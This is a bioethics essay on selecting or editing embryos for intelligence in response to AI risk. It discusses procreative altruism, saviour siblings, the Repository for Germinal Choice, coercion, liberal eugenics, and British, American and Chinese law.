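In *Procreative Altruism*, Douglas and Devolder (2013) defend choosing a child partly for other people's sake. They start from Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane's principle that parents who can select an embryo have significant moral reason to pick the child likely to have the best life. This principle takes no separate account of anyone else's welfare, and Douglas and Devolder use an imaginary case, Free-Rider, to show why this is a mistake.

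In one hypothetical case, a couple can implant one of two embryos. One would become Paul, whose genes dispose him to break promises and cheat whenever it benefits him, and the other would become Liza, who lacks this disposition. Both would have good lives. Paul's would be somewhat better for him, but Liza would do much more good for other people. Most of us think the couple has a significant reason to choose Liza, even if it isn't decisive. Douglas and Devolder therefore propose that parents who can select also have significant moral reason to choose the child who will add most to other people's well-being, or detract least from it. They point out that good parents already raise their children to be considerate as well as happy.

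Douglas and Devolder answer Kant's objection in two ways. First, parents who follow the principle do not treat the child merely as a means, because they must also give weight to the child's own well-being. Second, people already have children partly to make their own lives more fulfilling or to give an existing child a companion, and most of us accept this if they also respect the new child as an end. Parents could even give the child's welfare absolute priority and consider other people only when choosing between embryos with equally good prospects. Douglas and Devolder don't defend that version, but they say their view is compatible with it.

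This is a convincing defence of parents who choose, from two healthy embryos, the one more likely to help with AI. It does not extend to risky editing, because Douglas and Devolder discuss only selection, where the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that the parents harmed the child.

Procreative altruism does not clearly favour intelligence either. In Free-Rider, the couple chooses the more cooperative child over the one who would do better for himself. If clever people are as likely to build dangerous AI as to prevent it, altruistic parents should select for cooperativeness rather than intelligence. Douglas and Devolder accept that a trait's effects depend on what accompanies it. Competitiveness, for example, may lead to great achievements in an able person and frustration in a less able one. They expect wide agreement that empathy, imagination and practical reasoning are good for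 everyone, but they doubt that parents will be able to select for complex character traits soon, if ever. Parents who want to help humanity can buy a score for IQ, but the value of IQ to other people is disputed.

### Saviour siblings

Some parents have already selected a child to save someone's life. Molly Nash had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that destroys the bone marrow, and she needed stem cells from a donor with matching tissue. In 2000 her parents had a son from an embryo that doctors had tested for both the disease and the match. The doctors gave Molly blood from his umbilical cord. Ten years later, The Vindicator's *Savior Siblings* reported that she was alive at 16 and found her brother irritating. For a recessive disease, *The clinical application and challenges of preimplantation genetic testing* puts the chance that an embryo is both free of the disease and a match at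 3 in 16, so a couple with eight embryos has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one.

Children like Molly's brother are called saviour siblings. The fertility specialist Robert Winston complained that the practice used an unborn child as a commodity. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Are Saviour Siblings a Special Case in Procreative Ethics?*, reply that nearly everyone has children for reasons that serve somebody else, such as giving the first child a playmate, pleasing grandparents or having company in old age. It may be impossible to have a child purely for the child's own sake, since the child does not exist before conception.

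Not every such reason is acceptable. The philosopher Claudia Mills suggests that the benefits should go both ways and be of a kind that belongs to the relationship. Most of us, for example, would be pleased to hear that a friend had invited us to dinner because we tell good jokes, but hurt to hear that she did it to get a daily lift to work. A couple who had a child to get a housekeeper would fail both tests. Mills doubts that having a child as a saviour sibling passes, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think it does, because the new child gains a loving family in return and the parents act out of love for the child they already have.

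An enhanced child would pass the first of Mills's tests at least as easily. She would have loving parents and perhaps a better mind, and if the plan worked, it would save her too. The second test is harder to pass, because alignment research is not something children normally give their parents. A couple could say that they wanted a daughter anyway and hoped she would help to keep her brothers safe, which is fairly close to what the Nashes did. A company or ministry that wanted researchers could not say anything similar. It would value each child for an ability that any other member of the cohort could supply just as well.

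The two cases also differ in how much the child has to do. Collecting cord blood is painless and happens at birth, so a saviour sibling has usually done his job long before he can understand it. An enhanced child would still have hers to do when she grew up, and it might take her whole career. Her situation is closer to that of a saviour sibling whose family asks for more later on. The critical paper *Saviour siblings* reports that Winston asked whether a child whose cord blood failed to cure the patient would have to give bone marrow next.

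Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that a child conceived to be a donor for a sibling would have the same protection as any other child donor, and that a strong wish to save a sibling does not make a decision involuntary. They compare him to a child whose parents wanted someone to share their love of music and who grows up surrounded by it. She is more likely than most to become a musician, but her parents have not violated her autonomy if they put no pressure on her and make sure she knows about other ways to live. Parents who hope their child will work on AI risk could defend talking about AI at home in the same way.

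British law permits saviour siblings within limits. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended, lists the only purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, including finding a tissue match for a brother or sister with a serious medical condition that cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue could treat. The Act excludes whole organs, so a clinic cannot select a match because an older child needs an organ, as the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* explain. The list does not include intelligence, and BioNews reports that testing embryos for polygenic scores is unlawful in the UK.

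Britain's rules were once stricter. Sheehan (2014) describes two families who each wanted a baby who would be a match for a son with a blood disease. In 2002 the regulator approved the Hashmis' request because the tests would also protect the new baby from inheriting the disease. It refused the Whitakers because their baby was at no known risk and so would gain nothing from the tests. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago, and the regulator dropped the distinction in 2004. Parents in Britain can now select a child for someone else's medical benefit, but only to help a particular sick sibling.

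There is little evidence about how saviour siblings fare. Haude, McCarthy Veach and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Influencing the Decision-Making Process and Long-Term Interpersonal Outcomes for Parents*, interviewed nine parents who had used embryo testing because of Fanconi anaemia and found almost no regret, but they did not interview the children. Researchers know somewhat more about ordinary child donors, of whom there are thousands a year. Chan and Tipoe (2013), in *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics*, cite a study in which about a third of sibling donors felt that relatives and doctors had limited their chance to say no. Donors were also more anxious and had lower self-esteem than siblings who had not donated, though some families became closer.

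According to *Audit of Psychosocial and Palliative Care Support for Children*, donors tend to be happier and more confident when the transplant succeeds, but may blame themselves and feel like failures if the patient dies. Transplants of matched cord blood cure up to 90 percent of patients who do not have cancer, whereas a cohort of enhanced children might have a 1-in-20 chance or less of preventing a catastrophe. If they grew up believing that everyone's survival depended on them, they would probably have to live with failure, or with never knowing whether they had made a difference.

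The law lecturer Shih-Ning Then recommends that child donors have their own medical team and an advocate (Medical Xpress, *Child donors of blood stem cells and bone marrow to sick siblings*, 2019). An enhancement programme could copy this by giving every child an adviser with no stake in AI research.

### Designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that genetic enhancement ties people to the irreversible intentions of others, a worry that would remain even if everyone treated the children well. He said this could stop a person from seeing himself as "the undivided author of his own life" (quoted in New Humanist's *Getting better all the time*). He also feared that such people could not feel equal to their designers, because they could neither undo the designers' decision nor make a similar one about them. Levy's review of the book,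 also titled *The Future of Human Nature*, explains that Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

New Humanist objects that earlier generations always shape us, through the bodies we inherit and the world they leave behind. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, likewise understands the worry's appeal but finds that it gives no good reason to prohibit enhancement. Habermas can reply that a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject parts of it, but she can't do this with her genes.

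That is true, but it matters less for intelligence than for most traits. Genes that help a girl to reason do not commit her to any of her parents' opinions, and might help her to see what is wrong with them. Their plan for her is more likely to weigh on her than the genes are, and she can argue against the plan. But this makes Habermas's worry more serious for enhancement motivated by the AI emergency than for ordinary enhancement, because the founders of an AI safety programme already have a job in mind for the child, whereas parents who simply want a clever child let her decide how to use her intelligence.

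The American philosopher Joel Feinberg expressed a related concern as a child's right to an open future. He thought children have some rights that they cannot use until they grow up, and that adults must protect those rights until then. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives the example of someone who cuts off a baby's legs, which violates her right to walk later even though she can't yet walk. Feinberg had the same concern about Amish parents who kept their children out of ordinary schools and so ruled out most occupations. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that no special right is needed, because children's interests and their other rights justify whatever is sound in such claims. On either view, it matters whether higher intelligence would leave a child with more lives to choose from or fewer.

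Higher intelligence would mostly give the child more options. Someone with an IQ of 140 can become a carpenter or a physicist, while someone with an IQ of 90 probably can't become a physicist. General intelligence is useful in almost any life, unlike a body built for one sport. But at an IQ of 150, only about one person in 2,300 would be as intelligent as she is, which could make it harder to find friends. If the genetic variants chosen for intelligence also raised her risk of mental illness, that could harm her much more.

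Her conscience might limit her more than any of this. She would have more options than other people, but if she believed that she was one of the few people able to make AI safe, the emergency would make nearly all of those options seem selfish. A person of ordinary ability can become a gardener without expecting anyone to die as a result, but she might feel that she had no right to do so, or to have a family while she was young enough to do her best work.

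### The Repository for Germinal Choice

One group of children has already grown up with something like this purpose. In 1980 Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof eyeglasses, opened a sperm bank in California called the Repository for Germinal Choice. He believed that humanity was in genetic decline and, according to WNYC Studios' *Seminal Influence*, hoped to breed scientists and leaders who would reverse it. His first donors were Nobel laureates, including William Shockley, but no known child came from a laureate's sperm. Most of the donors were younger scientists and other high achievers. The bank had produced more than 200 children by the time it closed in 1999.

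The method was crude. If the donor has an IQ of 145, the mother has an IQ of 100, and children inherit about half of their parents' average advantage, the child's expected IQ is about 111. The journalist David Plotz traced some of the families, and his impression fits this estimate. IFLScience's *What happened to the children of the Nobel sperm bank* quotes him saying the children formed a bell curve "slid a bit to the right of average". Some were brilliant, most were very good students and some were mediocre.

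Writing in Slate in 2001, Plotz described 15 of the children, aged 6 to 19. Half a dozen reportedly had perfect school grades, and several were gifted at music, dance or mathematics. He warned that this was anecdote rather than data. The families had volunteered, and he had communicated directly with only three of the children, all of them teenage boys. Graham had asked parents to complete regular surveys, but few replied when he sent one out in the early 1990s. A programme that depended on monitoring its children for decades might have the same trouble.

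Twelve of the 15 knew they came from the sperm bank, and most seemed untroubled by it. They didn't think their parents had pushed them harder because of it. A 16-year-old whom Plotz calls Jon found out because he wanted to go to professional wrestling school as well as university, and his mother thought he should know that he had more potential than that. He said the news made him work a little harder. Another boy from the bank, whom Plotz calls Tom, was already a teenage father working long hours when he met his donor. According to Salon (2005), he was glad to have met the man but felt no bond with him.

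Doron Blake, the bank's second child, had a much more public life. He was using a computer at two and learning algebra in kindergarten, and a tester estimated his IQ at about 180 when he was six. His mother did not make him study, but she let reporters follow him from birth, and by 18 he had given about 100 interviews. In Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity*, he calls himself Graham's "ideal result" but rejects the idea of making geniuses. He found it hard to trust strangers, worried about letting people down and had not felt free to be what he wanted. Graham had hoped for great scientific discoveries, but Blake was studying comparative religion and wanted to teach at his old school.

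Plotz blames the publicity more than the sperm bank, and the contrast with the other children supports him. Being born for a purpose seems to do a child little harm if the parents mention it once and then forget it, but it can do a lot if strangers keep bringing it up. An enhanced cohort would probably grow up more like Blake did. The first children edited for intelligence would be famous whether or not their parents wanted it, and people afraid of AI would be watching to see what they did.

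Blake also said that he might have been drawn to mathematics and science if he had not been a prodigy in them as a child. He is only one person, but his remark suggests that expecting a gifted child to take up a subject can put the child off it.

### One percent of ten thousand

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants enhanced children to reduce the danger from AI. Suppose a programme produces 10,000 of them, tells them the truth and lets them do as they like. Very few people of any ability work on AI safety. If 1 percent of these children went into it, a high share by present standards, the programme would yield 100 researchers.

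| Share who choose AI safety | Researchers from 10,000 children | Children needed for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,000 |

A hundred extraordinary researchers could transform a small field. But if only ten of the 10,000 also have the judgement and other traits needed to solve alignment, and each of those ten has a 1 percent chance of choosing AI safety, there is about a 10 percent chance that any of them will. They might be more likely than the rest to choose it, since good judgement includes seeing which problems matter. Even so, the plan would depend on the career choices of very few people.

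The founders could get more researchers by producing more children, but any harm from the technique would then affect more children. If one edited child in fifty becomes seriously ill and 1 percent become researchers, there are two ill children for every researcher. Raising the share who become researchers to 10 percent would reduce this to one ill child for every five researchers. A planner who cared only about keeping that ratio low would therefore have a reason to pressure the children into research, which would make the charge of using them most convincing.

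Some ways of raising the share are unobjectionable. A programme could offer good teaching, interesting summer courses and well-paid jobs, ideally to gifted people of every origin. It could give scholarships to adults who agreed to spend a few years on safety research, as armies do with medical students. If AI still looked dangerous when the cohort grew up, many might volunteer without encouragement. Because people would remain free to refuse, nobody can count on these methods to raise the share from 1 percent to 50.

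Stronger methods would start earlier and be harder to refuse. The founders might send the children to special schools that prepared them only for AI research, pay parents according to the careers their children chose, or keep telling a fourteen-year-old that billions would die if she studied music instead. By Korsgaard's test, each of these would interfere with a child's choice about whether to contribute. So would hiding the purpose from her while steering her towards it. She would probably find out anyway, because advocates have published their reasons online.

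Pressuring the children would also make their later research less trustworthy. A warning from enhanced researchers that AI was too dangerous to build would be much less credible if the people who raised them had trained them from childhood to say so. The researchers would need to be free to conclude that the danger was exaggerated, or that somebody else should deal with it.

Benson-Tilsen wants parents to use the technology for their own reasons, and he expects a more capable population to handle AI better. Nobody would have a particular job in mind for any child, so the objection about using people is much weaker. But supporters of this plan then have to count only the people who would freely choose to do the research, and they cannot justify risks to the children by what a more obedient cohort might have achieved.

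## Parental choice and state programmes

Benson-Tilsen would leave most decisions about a child's genes to the parents, but a government that took the danger from AI seriously might want to do more than permit couples to select or edit embryos. It could fund the research and let people decide whether to use the results. It could also subsidize the procedure, reward couples for having it, instruct doctors to recommend it or, at the extreme, punish anyone who refused.

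A subsidy can become an incentive without anyone noticing. If IVF with embryo selection costs $30,000, a grant of that amount covers the cost for couples who already want it. A $50,000 grant also pays couples $20,000 to go through with it, and a couple in debt might accept hormone injections and an operation they would otherwise have refused.

None of the prominent advocates calls for compulsion. Yudkowsky and Soares mention subsidy only as one position in a debate people can have after AI development is halted, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for research with private money. Benson-Tilsen's policy, which he calls genomic liberty, is the most detailed. It would be a right against the state, like freedom of speech, though governments could still ban choices that were clearly very unsafe or that imposed extreme burdens on other citizens. Parents could choose an embryo in the hope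 that the child would contribute to science, but no law could make them do so.

He gives the strongest protection to parents who want no intervention. The only exception he considers is for a condition so severe that the child could never tell anyone how they felt, and he leans against even that.

His exception for extreme costs could count against intelligence enhancement. If it became clear that many somewhat brighter people would speed up dangerous AI, a government could cite that harm to justify a ban. He would require the harm to be clear, probable and large, and current evidence about AI does not come close to showing that.

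### The genetic supermarket

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a famous case for parental choice in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Singer quotes the footnote at length in *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*. Nozick noticed that biologists treated genetic engineering as a design problem, and so worried about what sort of people to produce and who should decide. He suggested a "genetic supermarket" that would meet the wishes of individual parents, within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that nobody would make a central decision about future human types. *Deregulating the Genetic Supermarket* (2000) connects this proposal with Nozick's wider view that the state should leave such matters to private individuals as far as possible.

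Leaving selection to parents has a practical advantage, because nobody knows which traits would help most with the risk from AI. If a ministry selected 10,000 children for IQ and good judgement turned out to matter more, the whole cohort would have the same weakness. Thousands of families choosing for their own reasons would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

Nicholas Agar gave a fuller account in his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*. He argues that people, who can already choose whether, when and with whom to have children, should also be free to choose some of their children's characteristics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberal eugenics rests on individual choice, a variety of values and up-to-date genetics, whereas authoritarian eugenics used coercion to promote social goods.

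The emergency argument fits neither description well. Parents would be free to choose, but their choices would be valued for the sake of a social good, human survival. A government that believed survival depended on more intelligent children would find it very difficult to stay indifferent, as a liberal government can, to whether a couple selects for health, intelligence or nothing at all.

Sparrow doubts that liberal eugenics can stay liberal, even without an emergency. In *Liberalism and Eugenics*, he argues that if the state leaves parents alone, they will largely determine the options open to their children, and existing ideas about the good life will shape what they choose. If the state protects children from their parents' choices, its own decisions become central again. State protection seems less worrying as long as it forbids only serious harm, as it already does with neglect. Leaving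 the choice to parents is a problem for Nozick's supermarket. If nine couples in ten bought the same company's score and picked the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, the result would look much like that of a state programme.

Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT) adds the condition that the technology be widely available, which neither permission nor a free market guarantees. He warns that if only a few people have access, a minority with bad aims might capture it, or those who have it might gradually abandon moral standards that most people share. People with a right to use the technology without interference may still be unable to afford it. He hopes that better methods will lower the price, and he wants more genetic data from people without European ancestry so that the scores work for them too.

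These measures would do little at first for people in poor countries. One reader told Benson-Tilsen that citizens of rich countries would have children whom people in rich and poor countries alike regarded as superior, and that the resentment would damage governance just when AI made good governance essential. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had mainly thought about inequality within a single country. He expects rich countries to get the technology first and the technology to then spread, as many others have. The objection is serious for his plan because an AI halt would need the cooperation of countries that might feel left behind.

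### Whether an emergency can override a refusal

Anyone who thinks the danger from AI overrides the objections to enhancement has to explain why it does not also override a parent's refusal. If an advocate would accept a one-in-fifty chance of serious illness for an edited child to make a catastrophe less likely, it is hard to see how they could object to forcing an unwilling woman to undergo IVF. The edited child has not consented either, and may face the greater risk.

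The advocate also cannot say that having children is a purely private matter, because if a couple's choice to enhance their child makes everyone safer, their refusal affects everyone as well. Cavaliere (2019), in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, argues more generally that decisions about having children affect the size and make-up of the whole population, so considering only the interests of the people making them is inadequate.

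One answer is that coercion is a separate and much graver wrong. Editing an embryo at the parents' request risks the child's health, but a state that forced a woman to have the procedure would also invade her body, decide which child she carried, and probably leave her to raise a child she had not wanted to have in that way. Most of us would require a far stronger reason for that, though such a reason could exist. Many countries have conscripted young men, some of whom died, to fight when national survival was at stake. Someone who accepts conscription cannot say that the state may never endanger an unwilling person's body for everyone's sake.

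Coercion might also backfire. Parents who resented the programme would be unlikely to encourage their children to work for it, and doctors might falsify records to protect their patients. Many people would stop trusting IVF clinics, much as India's sterilization campaign damaged ordinary family planning. These are strong practical reasons against coercion, but they depend on the circumstances. Compulsory schooling, for example, works despite some resistance. Someone who objects to coercion only because it would fail would have no objection to a coercive programme that worked.

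Perhaps force would be unnecessary because a few willing families would be enough. If each enhanced child has the same small, independent chance of growing up to make the discovery that prevents a catastrophe, whether a few families are enough depends on how small that chance is.

| Chance for each child | With 3,000 volunteers' children | With 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
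| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10% |

In the first row, the extra 7,000 children barely raise the chance of success, but in the second they more than double it. The table assumes that children whose parents were forced to take part would be as likely to help as the volunteers' children. That is doubtful, but even half the benefit would tempt a frightened government.

There may be enough volunteers, though. IVF accounts for nearly 100,000 American births a year, so if one in ten of those couples selected embryos for intelligence, they would have about 10,000 children a year that way. Fewer people would volunteer for a new kind of editing, but a careful programme would start with only a few children.

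The public-health tests of necessity and least infringement therefore rule out compulsion as long as voluntary methods can do as much, but they do not rule it out in every emergency. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen writes that goals about reproduction should not become collective goals "unless absolutely necessary". A government that believed in the emergency would say this condition had been met. He also notes that historical eugenicists weighed a large benefit to society against infringing one person's autonomy, and that this comparison seemed to justify coercion. The emergency argument invites the same comparison, with a much larger benefit.

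Advocates can avoid the problem by citing the danger from AI as another reason to offer enhancement, but never to override anyone's objections.

Douglas and Devolder see a similar danger in their own principle, that parents have moral reason to select children who will benefit others. Governments would have an incentive to enforce it because everyone would gain if parents followed it. Douglas and Devolder say that a slide into coercive eugenics "may well constitute a decisive objection" to adopting the principle, particularly in some illiberal societies. They are more hopeful about liberal democracies, which give parents great freedom over a child's moral education even though stricter rules might benefit everyone. They would also accept some social pressure on parents where it was likely to prevent harm to others.

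The comparison with moral education is reassuring in ordinary times but less so in an emergency, since nobody thinks that raising one generation badly would cause human extinction. During the COVID-19 emergency in 2020, many liberal governments ordered people to stay at home, which few of their citizens would have thought possible a year earlier.

### Compulsory moral enhancement

Philosophers have already debated whether the threat of extinction could justify compulsory enhancement, though of people's morals rather than their intelligence. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Persson and Savulescu's 2008 claim that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". They reasoned that the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it. Bronstein also doubted that many people would want it, but concluded that nobody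 should impose it on them.

Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, accepts that moral enhancement could help people do what they already believe is right. He objects to making it compulsory because he thinks freedom is essential to being human. Persson and Savulescu define "ultimate harm" as anything that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains that Rakić considers a compulsory programme itself a form of ultimate harm, since it might take away people's collective capacity for morality.

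This seems exaggerated. People who have lost much of their freedom can still care for one another and try to win it back, which is impossible after extinction. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) concede that totalitarian rule does less harm than extinction, but argue that humanity need not choose between the two because voluntary moral enhancement offers a third possibility.

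The people who volunteer for moral enhancement are unlikely to be the dangerous ones. Suppose that ten people in the world are both able and willing to start a deadly pandemic. If 90 percent of humanity chose to become more altruistic, all ten might be among those who declined, so a voluntary programme could improve billions of people and leave the danger almost unchanged. Anyone who thinks a handful of malicious people are the main threat therefore has a real argument for compulsion, but compulsion would require a state able to find those people and treat them.

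Intelligence enhancement can succeed without reaching everyone. If the aim is to solve alignment, only a few people need to find the answer, so it does not matter if millions of parents refuse to enhance their children. The case for compulsion is stronger if the aim is a public wise enough to restrain reckless AI developers, because that requires enhancing many people.

The two proposals also differ in how refusal affects other people. Persson and Savulescu have imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and stop them from committing atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend it on the grounds that it would leave people with extensive freedom and protect victims from harm. A couple who decline to select an embryo harm nobody. At worst, they fail to provide a possible benefit, and liberal societies are much less willing to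 punish people for that than for attacking someone.

By 2016 Persson and Savulescu had stopped taking a firm position on compulsion, as Rakić and Ćirković acknowledge. The critics' most useful warning is that the longer an instrument of repression exists, the more likely somebody is to misuse it, even if its founders never do. If the power to compel enhancement had a 1 percent chance of serious misuse each year, the chance would be about 26 percent over 30 years, which is roughly how long a programme would need to produce its first mature researchers.

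In their own proposal, Rakić and Ćirković argue that morally enhanced beings would make better moral judgements than we do. They conclude, disturbingly, that if such beings ever decided to wipe out ordinary people, we would have to accept that they were right. This gives people far too much authority just because they are enhanced. A government that thought this way would have no reason to listen to ordinary parents who said no.

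### Reserving enhancement for safety researchers

In 2013, people around MIRI considered the very different policy of keeping enhancement secret and reserving it for researchers working on safe AI and perhaps their supporters. This would put no pressure on the public, but it looked very hard to do.

Even if secrecy were possible, it would weaken consent. Adults in a secret programme could not ask an independent doctor about the treatment or compare their symptoms with those of people treated elsewhere. If the treatment harmed them, they might have to choose between getting proper care and keeping the secret. With embryos, parents would have to hide the procedure from their child's doctors and perhaps from the child.

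Secrecy would also remove almost everyone who could stop a mistake. Regulators would not see the results, and rival scientists could not point out errors, as they did once they had seen He Jiankui's data. A small group would decide who counted as a safety researcher and therefore who deserved greater intelligence. Several AI companies employ safety researchers, so the group would have to trust that none of them would move to a team working to make AI more capable. This is close to the capture by a minority that Benson-Tilsen fears, and the group's initial good intentions would not prevent it.

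Restricting access openly would be less objectionable. In 2013 one commenter suggested that organizations working on safe AI could pay for their employees to select embryos for intelligence, and that the parents could raise the children to care about the problem. Many employers already help pay for IVF. But staff might see the benefit as a test of commitment, especially if their managers used it, and the children would grow up among people who expected them to join the cause.

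### Current law

American law permits embryo selection and restricts editing indirectly. No federal law limits the traits clinics may test embryos for, so companies can sell predictions of intelligence. Professional bodies have so far advised against using polygenic scores in this way, but their advice is not binding.

By 2020 more than 50 countries had banned germline editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2020), which campaigns against such editing. The United States had no federal or state ban, but Congress obstructs editing through the budget. The Wilson Center's *How to optimize human biology* explains that spending laws prevent the National Institutes of Health from funding research that creates or destroys embryos, and give the Food and Drug Administration no money to review germline editing. Nobody can lawfully start a clinical trial without that review. Congress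 first added the restriction on reviews in 2015 and has to keep renewing it, so it could end the barrier by leaving the restriction out of a budget.

Withholding public money has not stopped research. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports Lainie Friedman Ross's complaint that limits on federal funding have left much of the work to private interests. Ross and her colleague Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before commercial interest gets ahead of the evidence. Public funding could pay for safety studies that a company has little reason to publish, and it would not have to promote enhancement.

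Britain regulates both practices directly. Clinics may not select embryos for intelligence, but some patients have got around this by requesting their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company for analysis. Clinics may not implant an embryo with edited DNA, and anyone who does could face up to ten years in prison. A separate licensing scheme allows clinics to replace faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own DNA. Licensed researchers may edit embryos and study them for up to 14 days.

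In China, clinics may test embryos for medical reasons, but not to choose a more intelligent child. Implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime since March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years in the most serious cases. The 2025 rules left room for state-supervised work on reproductive cells but did not repeal that law. A government can therefore forbid private editing and still keep the option of a programme under its own control.

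### Public opinion

The public is much more accepting of changing a baby's genes to prevent disease than to raise intelligence. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of American adults thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Only 19 percent thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent.

People are more willing to select embryos than to edit them. In 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues published a survey in *Science* that asked Americans about free services that would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 percent. About 38 percent said they would probably use embryo screening for this if they were already having IVF, 28 percent said they would probably use gene editing, and 68 percent said they would probably use a course to prepare for the entrance test.

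Respondents were also more willing to use these services if the researchers told them that most other people did. Parents could therefore feel pressure to select embryos even if no law required it, since each couple that did so would make the next couple a little more worried about leaving their child behind. Neither survey included a question about whether the danger from AI would change people's minds. A government could not assume that it would, or treat parents who wanted their child to get into a good college as supporters of an emergency programme.

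### Keeping a voluntary policy voluntary

The simplest safeguard is to set no target for the number of enhanced children. A government could instead judge the policy by whether couples who want the procedure can get it safely, so officials would have no reason to worry when others decline. Any subsidy should cover only the cost and be the same whether a couple selects against a disease, selects for intelligence or lets the doctor choose an embryo in the usual way.

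Benson-Tilsen warns that a policy can be wrong even if it forces no one. His example is a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. Paying only couples with high IQs to have more children would be objectionable for much the same reason, even if everyone who took the money was glad to have it.

Couples also need advice from someone who does not profit from their decision. An honest counsellor would tell them that choosing among five embryos adds only a few IQ points on average, and that a higher score might bring a higher risk of some mental illnesses. She should not tell them that humanity is depending on them. A government may publish its views on AI risk, but a doctor in a fertility clinic pressures a patient merely by raising the subject.

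Parents have to be able to refuse selection without being penalised. If insurers charged more for unselected children, or good schools preferred selected ones, parents would lose their choice even if the law stayed the same. US federal law forbids health insurers and most employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but it does not cover life insurance. Benson-Tilsen's proposed safeguards include protection against genetic discrimination, unbiased counselling, privacy, open licensing of the technology, and antitrust laws to prevent central control.

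Privacy conflicts with safety monitoring, because doctors cannot find out whether a selection method causes harm unless they know which children it produced. One reader of a proposal for genetic selection wanted everyone to have the right to keep the details of their own selection confidential, so that even their parents could not disclose them. An independent medical registry could respect most of that right by tracking the children's health under coded identities and refusing to give their names to schools, employers or AI organizations.

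The children should be able to criticize the policy. Benson-Tilsen thinks society should listen especially carefully to people whose parents chose their genes, because they can say whether the choice was a mistake. He would therefore allow a ban on making children so obedient that they could say only what they were told to. In the discussion of his essay *Genomic emancipation*, he said that clinics should not offer to make a child "super obedient" and that most probably would not, though he admitted that he did not know. Nobody can do this now, but an organization that wanted loyal safety researchers would have an obvious motive to try, so the law should forbid it rather than leave the decision to clinics.

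A right to refuse also needs protection during an emergency, when a frightened government would be most likely to suspend it if an ordinary majority in parliament were enough. Countries with written constitutions could include it among the rights that remain in force during a declared emergency, as many already do with the right not to be tortured. Courts would also have to stay open, so that a woman under pressure to take part could have a judge block the treatment before it began.
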